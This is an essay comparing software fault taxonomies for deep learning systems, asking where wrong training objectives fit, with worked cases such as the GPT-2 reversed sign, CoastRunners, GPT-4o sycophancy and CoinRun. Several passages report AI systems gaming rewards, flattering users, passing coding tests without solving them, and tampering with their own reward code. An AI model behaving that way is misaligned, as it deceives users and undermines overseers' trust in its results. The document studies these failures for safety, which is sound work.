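# Fault taxonomies of deep learning systems and the problem of wrong objectives

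## What counts as a fault, and what an unintended goal is

A fault taxonomy classifies the things that can go wrong inside a technical system. Software engineers compile these taxonomies from bug reports, code fixes and interviews with developers, and use them to decide what to test for and which debugging tools to build. In recent years they have compiled several for deep learning systems, the kind of software behind chatbots, image recognition and much of automated driving.

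Developers of a deep learning system choose a quantity for training to raise or lower, rather than writing rules for each situation, and the system's behaviour results from that training. So a system can run exactly as coded, without a crash or a warning, and still pursue a goal nobody wanted. Ordinary programs have this problem too, but in a milder form. Whether such behaviour counts as a fault depends on the standard used to judge the system, and computer scientists had worked out a fairly careful position on this before deep learning became common.

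### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference for the terms failure, error and fault. It sets out definitions whose history goes back to a joint committee that two engineering bodies formed in 1980. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

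Suppose a programmer types a plus instead of a minus in the line of a billing program that handles discounts. The wrong character is the fault. It stays dormant until the program runs that line for a customer with a discount. The program then stores a wrong total, which is the error, and when the bill goes out, the service has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, because a later step overwrites the wrong value or never reads it.

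Avižienis and colleagues judge "correct service" against the system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do, rather than against its specification. They treat the specification as a description of that function, possibly a poor one. A service can therefore fail either by departing from the specification or by following one that did not adequately describe the function. In the second case the fault is in the specification itself. It may be an omission or a wrong inclusion, and the causes they list include misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions and typing mistakes.

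They acknowledge that if the document is no longer the final authority, people may recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and failures become "subjective and disputable".

A fault can also come from a deliberate decision. The 2004 taxonomy sorts faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a person caused the fault and whether that person meant harm, and identifies 31 of the 256 possible combinations as likely. One viewpoint separates mistakes, which are unintended actions, from bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. Bad decisions generally come from trade-offs over performance, ease of use or cost, and the developer often learns that the decision was a fault only when the system misbehaves. Poor training objectives come about in much the same way.

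Verification means checking a system against given properties, while validation means checking the specification itself. When testers look for faults from the development phase, they generally compare the system's outputs with the specification. A test suite built on a wrong specification will therefore pass, and a better suite will give people more confidence in that result.

Under these definitions, a badly chosen training objective is a specification fault if the objective counts as part of the specification. Whether it should be called a fault at all is a separate question. The road-vehicle standards draw the line differently, with ISO 26262 covering faults and ISO 21448 covering specifications that are insufficient even though nothing has broken.

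### How training works

A deep learning model computes its output through layers of simple processing units. Each layer passes its results to the next, and every connection between units has a weight, an adjustable number that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes, and that the patterns the model comes to rely on emerge from this process rather than being programmed by hand.

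To train a model, developers need data and an objective. Take a program that sorts photographs. The data are n photographs x₁ to xₙ with their correct labels y₁ to yₙ. The objective is a loss function, a formula ℓ for how wrong an output is, and training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output for photograph i. Nothing else about the developers' wishes enters the calculation. If they care about a kind of photograph that is missing from the data, or a kind of mistake that ℓ does not penalise, the formula contains no trace of it.

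Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with points. An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and a reward function awards points for what happens. Training then makes the actions that earned more points more likely. Developers also train chatbots such as ChatGPT this way, after a first phase of learning from text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. There are usually several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result.

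Finally, developers judge the trained model by a performance metric, which can differ from the objective. For the photograph sorter, the metric might be the share of correct labels. That share changes in jumps, so the training procedure can't use it to tell which small adjustments help. Developers therefore train on a smoother loss and report the share. This difference is normal and mostly harmless. It can even help, because a metric that differs from the objective is one of the few things that might reveal a wrong objective.

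### Where the goal gets lost

Between what people want and what a trained system does there are three steps:

intention → written objective → code → learned behaviour

An objective implementation error occurs when the designers choose a suitable loss or reward but the program computes something else. Objective misspecification occurs when the code correctly computes the objective the designers wrote, but that objective does not capture what they wanted. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the objective is suitable and correctly coded, but the trained model pursues a different goal in new situations.

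The chain is less clear in practice. Designers often write the objective down only as code, so an outsider who sees only a corrected line cannot easily tell whether the old line was a coding mistake or correctly expressed a bad objective.

The reward score offers a partial test, though. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way and still scores highly on that reward, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly. One can extend this test to implementation errors, where the system scores highly on the formula in the code and poorly on the formula the designers intended. Recomputing the intended formula on a sample of outputs would expose an implementation error, and trying the system in changed surroundings may expose a misgeneralised goal.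 No such calculation exists for misspecification, so somebody has to look at the behaviour and judge that it is not what was wanted.

Goal misgeneralisation needs the most explanation because models often fail in new situations, and most of those failures have little to do with goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle, collecting negative reward that it could have avoided by standing still. Its abilities had carried over to the new situation, but the intended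 goal had not.

Their definition requires two things of the model in the new setting. It must still be capable of the intended task, in the sense that a little further tuning would enable it to do the task, and its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so the definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

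Langosco and colleagues quantify the same distinction. They compute two probabilities for a path τ that the agent follows in the new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that a reward maximiser would follow that path, averaged over many candidate rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that a mechanical rule with no reward would produce it, averaged over many rules. The goal has misgeneralised if the true reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the goal's former location were goal-directed, and 0.0674 for paths that were mostly random wandering. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge by watching the agent.

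Writers on AI safety disagree about whether the specification is at fault in such cases. Shah and colleagues call it correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes goal misgeneralisation to a specification that is "underspecified", meaning that several goals fit it on the training data but differ on new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes under-specification as a common cause of the other problem, misspecification. The disagreement is mostly about how much the word "specification" covers. The agent with the spheres had a correct specification if the word means only the reward function, but an incomplete one if it also includes the training situations, which never showed a misleading guide. The narrower sense is more useful for sorting faults, since developers repair reward functions and training data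 in different ways, but a taxonomy could reasonably use the wider one.

The breaks can also occur together. The Google DeepMind paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained models in environments that allowed minor abuses such as flattering the user. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and change their reward function. The training rewarded the wrong behavior, and the models then extended it to situations where training had not rewarded it.

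Getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, popularly called reward hacking, can result from a fault in more than one link. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, describes a model that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without solving the problems. The fault was in the written objective if there were too few tests, or in the code if a bug in the scoring program let the model pass.

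### Four test examples

Four well-documented cases, A to D, cover all three breaks. A, B and D come from past research, while C happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Example A is a reversed sign. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in a version with 774 million parameters. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushed GPT-2 towards text that the reward model rated highly. Optimising the rating alone tends to produce incoherent text, so the team subtracted a penalty for straying from ordinary language:

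R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here x is the opening text, y the continuation and r the rating. The logarithm compares how probable y is under the model in training, π, and under the original model, ρ, while β sets the weight of the penalty. A rewrite of the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, which somebody would have noticed quickly, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Training therefore in effect maximised −r while still keeping the model close to natural language. The labellers were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished.

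Here the code did not correctly implement the written objective, which makes the case easy to classify in the 2004 terms. The altered code is the fault, the reversed values during training are the error, and the text the model wrote is the failure.

The same paper also contains a misspecification. The team trained a model on 60,000 human judgements for a summarising task, and it mostly copied. On news articles, 98% of the sentences in its summaries were copied from the source. Labellers preferred those summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. No sign error was involved; the ratings measured something other than the quality the researchers had in mind, as they acknowledge.

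Example B comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the course quickly, but it gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

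The game computed its score correctly, and the agent was very good at raising it. The problem arose when the researchers turned their intention into a written objective. They had put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark for racing games because they "assumed" that the score would reflect finishing the race. The 2004 list of specification faults includes unwarranted assumptions, in almost those words. DeepMind (2020) gives a slightly different diagnosis. It treats the targets as a shaping reward, which gives extra points along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that an agent gains nothing by returning to where it started, whereas the boat gained points on every lap. Under both diagnoses, the problem was the choice of reward.

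Example C is the flattering chatbot. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the affair, attributes the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback and says that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time.

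In the second account, from 2 May, OpenAI says the update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for how the signals were weighted. It also says that several changes may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial separately.

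Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. But the metrics for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward, so they could do little to reveal a flaw in that reward. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

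The failure is again in the step from intention to written objective, though this case is less clear than that of the boat. As defined above, the objective is whatever training is set up to raise, which here was a mix of reward signals. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the code computed a different mix from the one its staff had chosen, so by that definition the fault was in the objective and not in its implementation. A taxonomist could reasonably hesitate, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and one could argue that it is the real specification and the reward mix a bad implementation of it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute places incidents related to sycophancy under failures of specification and validation, which seems right.

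In Example D, the missed coin, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a simple arcade game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left, dodges obstacles and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, the agent was good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

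The agent did pick up some coins. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, so it seems to have reached nearly all of those coins just by running into them on its way. Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent had learned in place of "get the coin" by making the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

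The reward function and the code were both correct. The problem arose between the code and the learned behaviour, because "go right" and "get the coin" earned identical points in every training level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of those levels greatly reduced the problem. This fix changes the training data but not the reward, so a taxonomy that sorts faults by what developers changed would probably put D under data, if it included the case at all.

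Example A, a reversed sign, is a coding bug, so any taxonomy of deep learning faults should have a category for it. It is harder to say whether each taxonomy has a category for B and C, where the system correctly maximised the wrong objective, and whether it has one for D, where the objective was right but the model learned something else.

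## Requirements faults in older software classifications and the first deep learning bug studies

Software testers had categories for wrong requirements long before anyone classified deep learning bugs. Boris Beizer published one bug taxonomy in 1984 and another in the second edition of *Software Testing Techniques* (1990). The 1990 taxonomy, as Otto Vinter amended it, gives each bug a numerical code whose digits go from general to specific. For example, code 3222.3 is for a structural bug (3) in processing (32), under expression evaluation (322), arithmetic (3222), and use of a sign (3222.3).

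Beizer's codes beginning with 1 cover requirements and features. They separate a requirement that is wrong (111x) from one that is correct as stated but undesirable (112x). Other codes in this group cover requirements that are incomplete, contradictory, or unverifiable, meaning that testers could run a test but couldn't tell whether its outcome was right. Codes beginning with 2 cover cases where the requirement is known or assumed to be correct but the implementation is wrong. The division between the two groups is close to the distinction between objective misspecification and objective implementation error.

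The four examples fit this scheme fairly well. The reversed sign (A) falls under code 3222.3. The boat race (B) belongs with the requirements faults. The researchers asked for a high game score and got one, so the requirement was either wrong or correct as stated but undesirable, depending on how charitably one reads it. The flattering chatbot (C) could go in the same place, or under conflicting requirements, since OpenAI's own Model Spec discourages sycophancy. The missed coin (D) is harder to place because Beizer's taxonomy was made for hand-written programs. It has a code for incomplete specifications, which leave out cases that programmers then never implement, but this fits D only if "specification" includes the training levels.

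However, one could also treat a reward function as part of the program, in which case B looks like code 321x, an inappropriate algorithm that the programmer implemented correctly. The code does what its author meant on both readings, but someone who files B under requirements will ask what the system is for, while someone who files it under algorithms will look for a better algorithm.

Beizer concedes that some of these classification decisions are subjective. If a programmer writes ABCD where the program needs ABCE, the bug's category depends on whether the programmer believed ABCD was the correct variable or just hit the wrong key. A corrected line of reward code is hard to classify for the same reason.

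Other classifications of the period also included requirements faults. *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) surveyed the faults that testers had reported in one large industrial system. It counted requirements faults alongside design and coding faults, but surveyed only design and coding faults in depth.

A later scheme from NASA matters more here because machine learning researchers later used it. In *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment*, Shull, Feldman and colleagues (2007) wanted to pool NASA's records of software inspections, in which colleagues read a document or a piece of code and log whatever looks wrong. They had 1,334 inspections and 6,110 defects from three groups that had used different categories. They started from *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, an IBM scheme from 1992 designed to stay consistent from one phase of a project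 to the next. The categories that suited design and code did not work for requirements documents, so the team wrote a separate list for those: clarity, completeness, compliance, consistency, correctness, testability and other. Only one group supplied data on requirements. Of its 745 defects, 286 concerned unclear wording or organisation, and 81 were statements that inspectors considered incorrect.

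The NASA scheme had a category for wrong requirements, but it was on a separate list from the one for code, and people found these faults by reading a requirements document. *Defect categorization* (Seaman, Shull and colleagues, 2008) described the work of reconciling the records.

It probably matters whether a list has the right category, because testers use these lists to decide what to look for. *Bug Taxonomies* (Vijayaraghavan and Kaner, 2003) describes three testers who spent ten minutes listing ways an online shopping cart could fail. Their list had nothing on performance or foreign customers. When given a simplified taxonomy, they came up with slow searches at peak hours, foreign characters that corrupt the database, and trouble with orders from abroad. The second session ran five minutes longer and the testers had already warmed up, so this is more an anecdote than an experiment,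 but the result is roughly what one would expect.

### Bugs in a framework and bugs in a program

A deep learning framework, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, is a library of ready-made code for building and training models. Programmers rarely write the mathematics of a neural network themselves and instead call the framework's functions, which make up its application programming interface (API).

An arithmetic mistake in a framework's loss function is a framework bug, and it affects everyone who calls the function. If the function is correct but a programmer passes it the data in the wrong order, the bug is in the program. In a third case, both the function and the call are correct, but the loss does not capture what the programmer wants from the model.

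A study of framework bugs can't find the third situation, because a framework's maintainers undertake that each function computes what its documentation describes and don't know what a particular user hopes to achieve with it. A study of program bugs could find it in principle, but in practice a lot depends on how the researchers define a program bug. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (2022) defines program bugs as those "caused by the incorrect usage of the DL framework". That definition also excludes a wrong objective, because nobody has misused the framework.

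Thung, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *An empirical study of bugs in machine learning systems*, studied three open-source frameworks: Apache Mahout for data mining, Lucene for information retrieval and OpenNLP for natural language processing. They labelled 500 bug reports and fixes by hand using the categories of Seaman and colleagues, according to Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. Algorithm/method bugs made up 22.6% of the total, non-functional bugs (such as breaches of coding standards) 15.6%, and assignment/initialization bugs 13%.

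All three names appear in the 2007 NASA list for design and code, and none appears in the list for requirements, so Thung and colleagues probably used only the first list. That would have been a natural choice, since they were working from bug databases and code repositories and the requirements list was made for reading a different kind of document. The category for wrong requirements may therefore have dropped out at the first step, without anyone deciding that machine learning systems have no such faults.

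### 175 TensorFlow bugs

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs*, turned to programs that use a framework. They collected 87 bugs from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 88 from the change histories of 11 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. On Stack Overflow, they reviewed the top 500 results of a search that excluded the words "how", "install" and "build" to avoid questions about installing TensorFlow. But the filter would also have removed a question like "how should I define the loss for this task?", where one might expect to find a misspecified objective.

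They sorted the bugs by root cause:

| Root cause | Meaning | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| API change | A new version of TensorFlow no longer accepts the old code | 44 (25%) |
| Incorrect model parameter or structure | An unsuitable setting, such as the learning rate, or a missing part of the network | 38 (22%) |
| API misuse | The program violates an assumption behind a TensorFlow function | 33 (19%) |
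| Unaligned tensor | An array of numbers has the wrong shape | 24 (14%) |
| Confusion with the computation model | The programmer misunderstands how TensorFlow orders its calculations | 17 (10%) |
| Structure inefficiency | The program runs too slowly | 3 (2%) |
| Others | Mostly ordinary programming mistakes | 16 (9%) |

The most common of the four symptoms was an error or crash, with 112 bugs. Another 40 led to "low effectiveness", meaning unexpected output such as very poor accuracy or loss. Nine made the program slow, and 14 had no known symptom.

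The list of causes does not include requirements. Zhang and colleagues knew the scheme of Seaman and colleagues, and explain that they wrote new categories because they wanted less abstract ones for deep learning. That reason has no particular bearing on requirements. They do explain that they left out faults in training data because such faults are different in nature and call for other sources, such as the history of a data set. Example D would therefore fall outside the study if we locate its fault in the training levels.

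A trained model makes some mistakes even when the program is correct, so a single wrong output is weak evidence of a bug. Zhang and colleagues found that developers recognised these bugs by comparing the model's overall accuracy and loss with a threshold, or by watching whether accuracy rose and loss fell during training. A model that has learned the wrong objective well will have a low loss, and it will also pass the accuracy check unless accuracy happens to measure what the developers wanted.

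Two of their cases are related to the objective but do not misspecify it. In one, the program computed cross-entropy, a standard loss that multiplies each correct label y by the logarithm of the model's output ŷ for that label. When y was 0 and ŷ approached 0, the computer had to evaluate 0 × log 0, which is undefined, and on some data sets training crashed after about 8,000 rounds. The recommended fix was to add a tiny constant to ŷ. The loss was a sound choice, but the code failed to compute it, so this is an objective implementation error.

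In the other case, a programmer was training a model to classify examples as yes or no and could not get its accuracy above 69%. About 69% of the examples were zeros, so the programmer suspected that the model was outputting zero every time. Trying other loss functions changed nothing. The fault was in the performance metric, which calculated accuracy from the model's raw outputs without first converting them to values between 0 and 1. The programmer noticed only because the accuracy looked suspiciously low, and might well have missed an error that inflated it.

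### Five libraries and Beizer's categories

In *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) extended the work to five libraries: Caffe, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch. They found 415 bugs in 2,716 Stack Overflow posts that contained code and had high scores from readers, and another 555 in 500 GitHub commits (saved changes to code) with "fix" in the title.

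Islam and colleagues adapted Beizer's taxonomy to classify types of bug, but their types do not cover requirements, although this is the study in which one would most expect them to. The types are API bugs, coding bugs, data bugs, and structural bugs inside or outside the model, with subtypes such as logic, initialization and processing. Most of these have counterparts in Beizer's 1990 codes beginning with 3, 4 and 5, but none corresponds to his requirements codes. The comparison is approximate because Islam and colleagues cite the 1984 book. They call its taxonomy "well vetted" and say that they added types as the data required, but they do not mention requirements.

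Their rule for including posts may be enough to explain why they dropped the requirements category. They counted a post as a deep learning bug if the best accepted answer corrected how the questioner used the library. A post answered with "your code is fine, but you are training for the wrong thing" would not have qualified, so a requirements category would have stayed nearly empty even if they had kept it.

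Data bugs were the most common type on Stack Overflow, at 26%, and together with logic bugs they made up more than 48%. On average, more than 66% of bugs caused a crash, while 12% caused "incorrect functionality", in which the program behaves unexpectedly without an error or warning. A wrong objective would produce this kind of silent fault.

Islam and colleagues (2019) adapted their list of root causes from Zhang and colleagues (2018), but the labels changed meaning. In the 2018 study, "structure inefficiency" meant a slow program and accounted for 2% of bugs. In the 2019 study, it means a model that performs badly and accounts for 37% of the Caffe bugs on Stack Overflow. One example is a digit recogniser whose accuracy stayed at about 55%. An expert replaced the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, but left the loss unchanged. "Incorrect model parameter or structure" mainly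 produced poor results in the 2018 study but mainly produces crashes in the 2019 study. Percentages listed under the same label are therefore not comparable between the two studies.

Bugs from Stack Overflow and GitHub also seem to differ more than Islam and colleagues suggest. API changes caused 9% of the TensorFlow bugs on Stack Overflow and 58% of those on GitHub, and 7% and 51% for Keras. Islam and colleagues conclude that the pattern is similar because a statistical test showed no significant difference across the libraries (P = 0.25). But these gaps are large, and a test on only five libraries can easily miss a real difference.

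The categories were also hard to apply. After the first 5% of the posts, the two people labelling them agreed about as often as chance would predict. Their agreement score rose to 82% after a training session and later exceeded 90%.

### The nearest category to a wrong objective

In the study by Thung and colleagues, the category closest to a wrong objective is algorithm/method, which accounts for 22.6% of the bugs. The NASA definition of this category includes calling "an inappropriate function for the algorithm being implemented", which is at least a wrong choice rather than a slip. But the bug reports concern the tools themselves, so the category can't include cases where a user trained a model towards the wrong goal.

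Zhang and colleagues come closest with "incorrect model parameter or structure". Someone could stretch "inappropriate parameter" to include an unsuitable loss function, or badly chosen weights for several reward signals, as in Example C. The symptom would then have to be classed as low effectiveness, under its "other unexpected outputs", because Examples B and C both scored well on the measures their developers were watching. Even the reversed sign in Example A does not fit this scheme well. It is an ordinary slip with no special connection to TensorFlow, so it would probably go under "Others".

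Islam and colleagues' "processing bug" category covers an incorrect choice of algorithm and resembles Beizer's code 321x. If the loss counts as part of the training procedure, a badly chosen loss would be a processing bug outside the model. On Stack Overflow, processing bugs outside the model made up 1% of the TensorFlow bugs and 0% for the other four libraries, and Islam and colleagues traced all of them to API misuse.

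## The 2020 taxonomy of 92 deep learning faults

Islam and colleagues adapted an old taxonomy, but their version lacked its requirements categories. Humbatova and colleagues decided against a ready-made taxonomy such as Beizer's because the classes of fault are hard to list in a field that is still changing. They built their categories from the bottom up, using code fixes, forum posts and interviews. Their final taxonomy, which they presented at a software engineering conference in 2020, has 92 types of fault in five groups.

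Researchers still sort faults by these types. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed et al., 2025) maps benchmark faults onto them, and *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova et al., 2024) uses them as its reference list.

Humbatova and colleagues define a deep learning fault as having occurred when a component's behaviour is "inadequate for the task at hand" and the root cause is a human mistake during development or training. They judge behaviour against the task rather than the code or a written specification, which puts them close to Avižienis and colleagues. They point out that a network can misbehave even when the code that builds it is free of bugs, for example because its training data were unrepresentative. They also borrow the phrase "functionally insufficient" from a 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, which is slightly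 odd because that standard is about hazards that arise although nothing has broken.

The boat race (B) is a fault under this definition because circling a lagoon is inadequate for the task of racing, and choosing the game score as the reward was a human mistake. The flattering chatbot (C) is also a fault. The missed coin (D) is less clear because Langosco and colleagues kept the coin in one place on purpose, but a developer who did the same thing without noticing would have made a mistake that fits the definition. The definition can therefore include wrong objectives, but whether the taxonomy contains any depends on what the team collected.

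### Collecting the evidence

The GitHub search covered Python projects that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the team split the search by file size, in steps of 250 bytes, and ran 6,000 queries. They dropped unpopular projects and those with fewer than five contributors, fewer than 100 commits or no open issues, then removed tutorials, books and collections of code samples by hand, which left 564 projects.

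From these they gathered issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that developers had labelled "bug", "defect" or "error", and commits whose message combined "fix" or "solve" with a word such as "bug" or "problem". For each framework they then picked up to 100 projects, favouring those with the most issues and pull requests. The total was 8,577 issues and pull requests and 28,423 commits.

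The team checked 100 random items and found that 97 had nothing to do with the use of a deep learning framework and were mostly about general programming bugs. They therefore listed all 11,986 word stems in the material, discarded those that appeared in fewer than ten items, and read through the remaining 3,076. They picked out 105 that suggested deep learning, such as "layer", "train" and "tensor", and kept only items containing at least one of them. This left 1,981 commits and 1,392 issues and pull requests.

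These filters may have excluded some wrong objectives. A developer who realises that a model is learning the wrong thing and rewrites its loss could easily describe the commit as an improvement or a new experiment, and the filters would exclude it in either case.

They searched Stack Overflow for questions that were about the three frameworks and had an accepted answer. They left out questions whose titles contained "how", "install" or "build", as Zhang and colleagues had. They kept the 1,000 most viewed questions for each of TensorFlow and Keras, and all 653 for PyTorch.

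The authors then labelled 1,059 artefacts: 477 Stack Overflow discussions, 271 issues and pull requests, and 311 commits. At least two of them read each artefact and wrote a short label for the root cause of the problem. Their software showed them the labels already in use, which kept the names consistent, though they acknowledge that this goes against strict open coding. If two readers disagreed, a third looked at the artefact. All the authors discussed 111 artefacts in a meeting.

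The authors set aside artefacts that fixed nothing, bugs in the frameworks themselves, ordinary programming errors such as a wrong stopping condition in a loop, and cases where they could not trace the cause. Only 149 artefacts, or 14%, described an identifiable deep learning fault.

The researchers worked in six rounds and stopped when a round produced no new group of faults. The sixth round still yielded 13 new types of fault from 48 relevant artefacts, so a seventh would presumably have found more. The absence of a rare type from the mined material is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't occur.

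Humbatova and colleagues expected the two websites to show mostly problems in code, so they also interviewed ten researchers and ten practitioners. Twelve of the 20 came from personal contacts, four from Stack Overflow's top answerers, and four from Upwork, a platform for freelancers. The interviewees' experience with deep learning ranged from three months to nine years, with a median of three.

The interviews lasted 37 minutes on average and opened with a general question about the problems and bugs people had faced. The interviewers then asked whether the person had ever had trouble with training data, model structure, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the loss function or hardware, and followed up whenever the answer was yes.

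Two evaluators tagged each transcript, and they disagreed mostly about which passages to tag. Of the 297 passages they marked, 196 were tagged by only one evaluator, while just six received different tags from the two. Moderators kept 146 of the 196 single-evaluator tags, which made up more than half of the 245 tags that resulted. Another 19 tags were later dropped as too general, leaving 226.

Twenty-seven of the 92 fault types came only from the interviews. To check the taxonomy, the team divided it into 15 categories and surveyed 21 other developers (10 researchers and 11 practitioners). The team asked them whether they had encountered each kind of fault and, if so, how severe it was and how much effort it took to find and fix.

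### The five groups

The authors report two counts for every category, one for the mined artefacts and one for the interview tags.

| Group | What it covers | Mined | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Type and structure of the network, its layers and their settings | 29 | 45 |
| Tensors and Inputs | Data with the wrong shape, type or format | 53 | 20 |
| Training | Training data and their preparation, hyperparameters, loss function, optimiser, testing | 37 | 160 |
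| GPU Usage | Use of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation | 10 | 1 |
| API | Calls to the framework's functions that are wrong, missing or misplaced | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 149 | 226 |

The distribution of faults differs greatly between the two sources. Training accounts for 25% of the mined faults and 71% of the interview tags, while Tensors and Inputs accounts for 36% of the mined faults and only 9% of the tags. Only one fault type, a missing data preparation step, is among the five most frequent in both sources.

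Part of the reason is probably that some faults are easy to notice because they cause a crash or an error message. Humbatova and colleagues calculated how often this happened in each category of mined faults. The rates were highest in the categories that dominate the mined material: 100%, 86% and 80% for three kinds of wrong input, 85% for layer settings, 80% for API faults and 76% for tensors of the wrong shape. These percentages imply that 71 of the 86 faults in these categories caused a crash or an error, so such faults make up at least 48% of everything the team mined.

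The published rates do not include one for loss functions. A program with a badly chosen loss usually runs to the end, without producing an error message that someone could post on a forum. The rates also exclude the interviews, because interviewees often didn't know whether a fault had caused a crash. One interviewee described loading data with the dimensions in the wrong order and still did not understand how the program had run.

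All the interviewees from Stack Overflow agreed that its questions don't fully represent the problems developers meet in their work. One called them "two worlds, completely different worlds", and another said many of the questions came from beginners who had not understood the documentation. The authors think training problems are scarce on Stack Overflow and GitHub because posting a question or an issue there usually can't solve them.

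### Where a wrong objective might go

The fault types closest to a wrong objective are all in the Training group. Four are in the Loss Function category and together account for 7 mined faults and 16 interview tags. Two others deal with the performance metric and the labels.

| Category | Type | Mined | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss Function | Wrong selection of loss function | 1 | 11 |
| Loss Function | Wrong loss function calculation | 5 | 4 |
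| Loss Function | Missing loss function | 0 | 1 |
| Loss Function | Missing masking of invalid values | 1 | 0 |
| Validation/Testing | Wrong performance metric | 1 | 1 |
| Training Data Quality | Wrong labels for training data | 1 | 12 |

A wrong calculation is an error in a loss function that developers wrote themselves, so this type is effectively an objective implementation error. The reversed sign (A) fits here, unless a labeller had dismissed it as an ordinary programming mistake. Missing masking, where the program fails to set invalid values to zero, is also an error in implementing a sound plan.

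Humbatova and colleagues describe wrong selection as the use of a badly chosen or ready-made loss function, which "may not adequately represent the optimisation goals" of the model. Taken literally, that is close to a definition of objective misspecification. Interviewees often complained that frameworks gave them little help with writing their own loss functions. A developer without that help may settle for a loss that is roughly right. This would be a trade-off made for convenience, and so a bad decision in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues.

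Wrong selection, an error of choice, makes up 1 of the 149 faults mined from websites (0.7%) and 11 of the 226 interview tags (4.9%), a share about seven times as large. Wrong calculation, a coding error, is somewhat more common among the mined faults (3.4%) than among the tags (1.8%). Other errors of choice or judgement also came up mostly in interviews. An unsuitable network structure accounts for 1 mined fault and 15 tags, and unbalanced training data accounts for no mined faults and 11 tags.

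I would not put much weight on the factor of seven.

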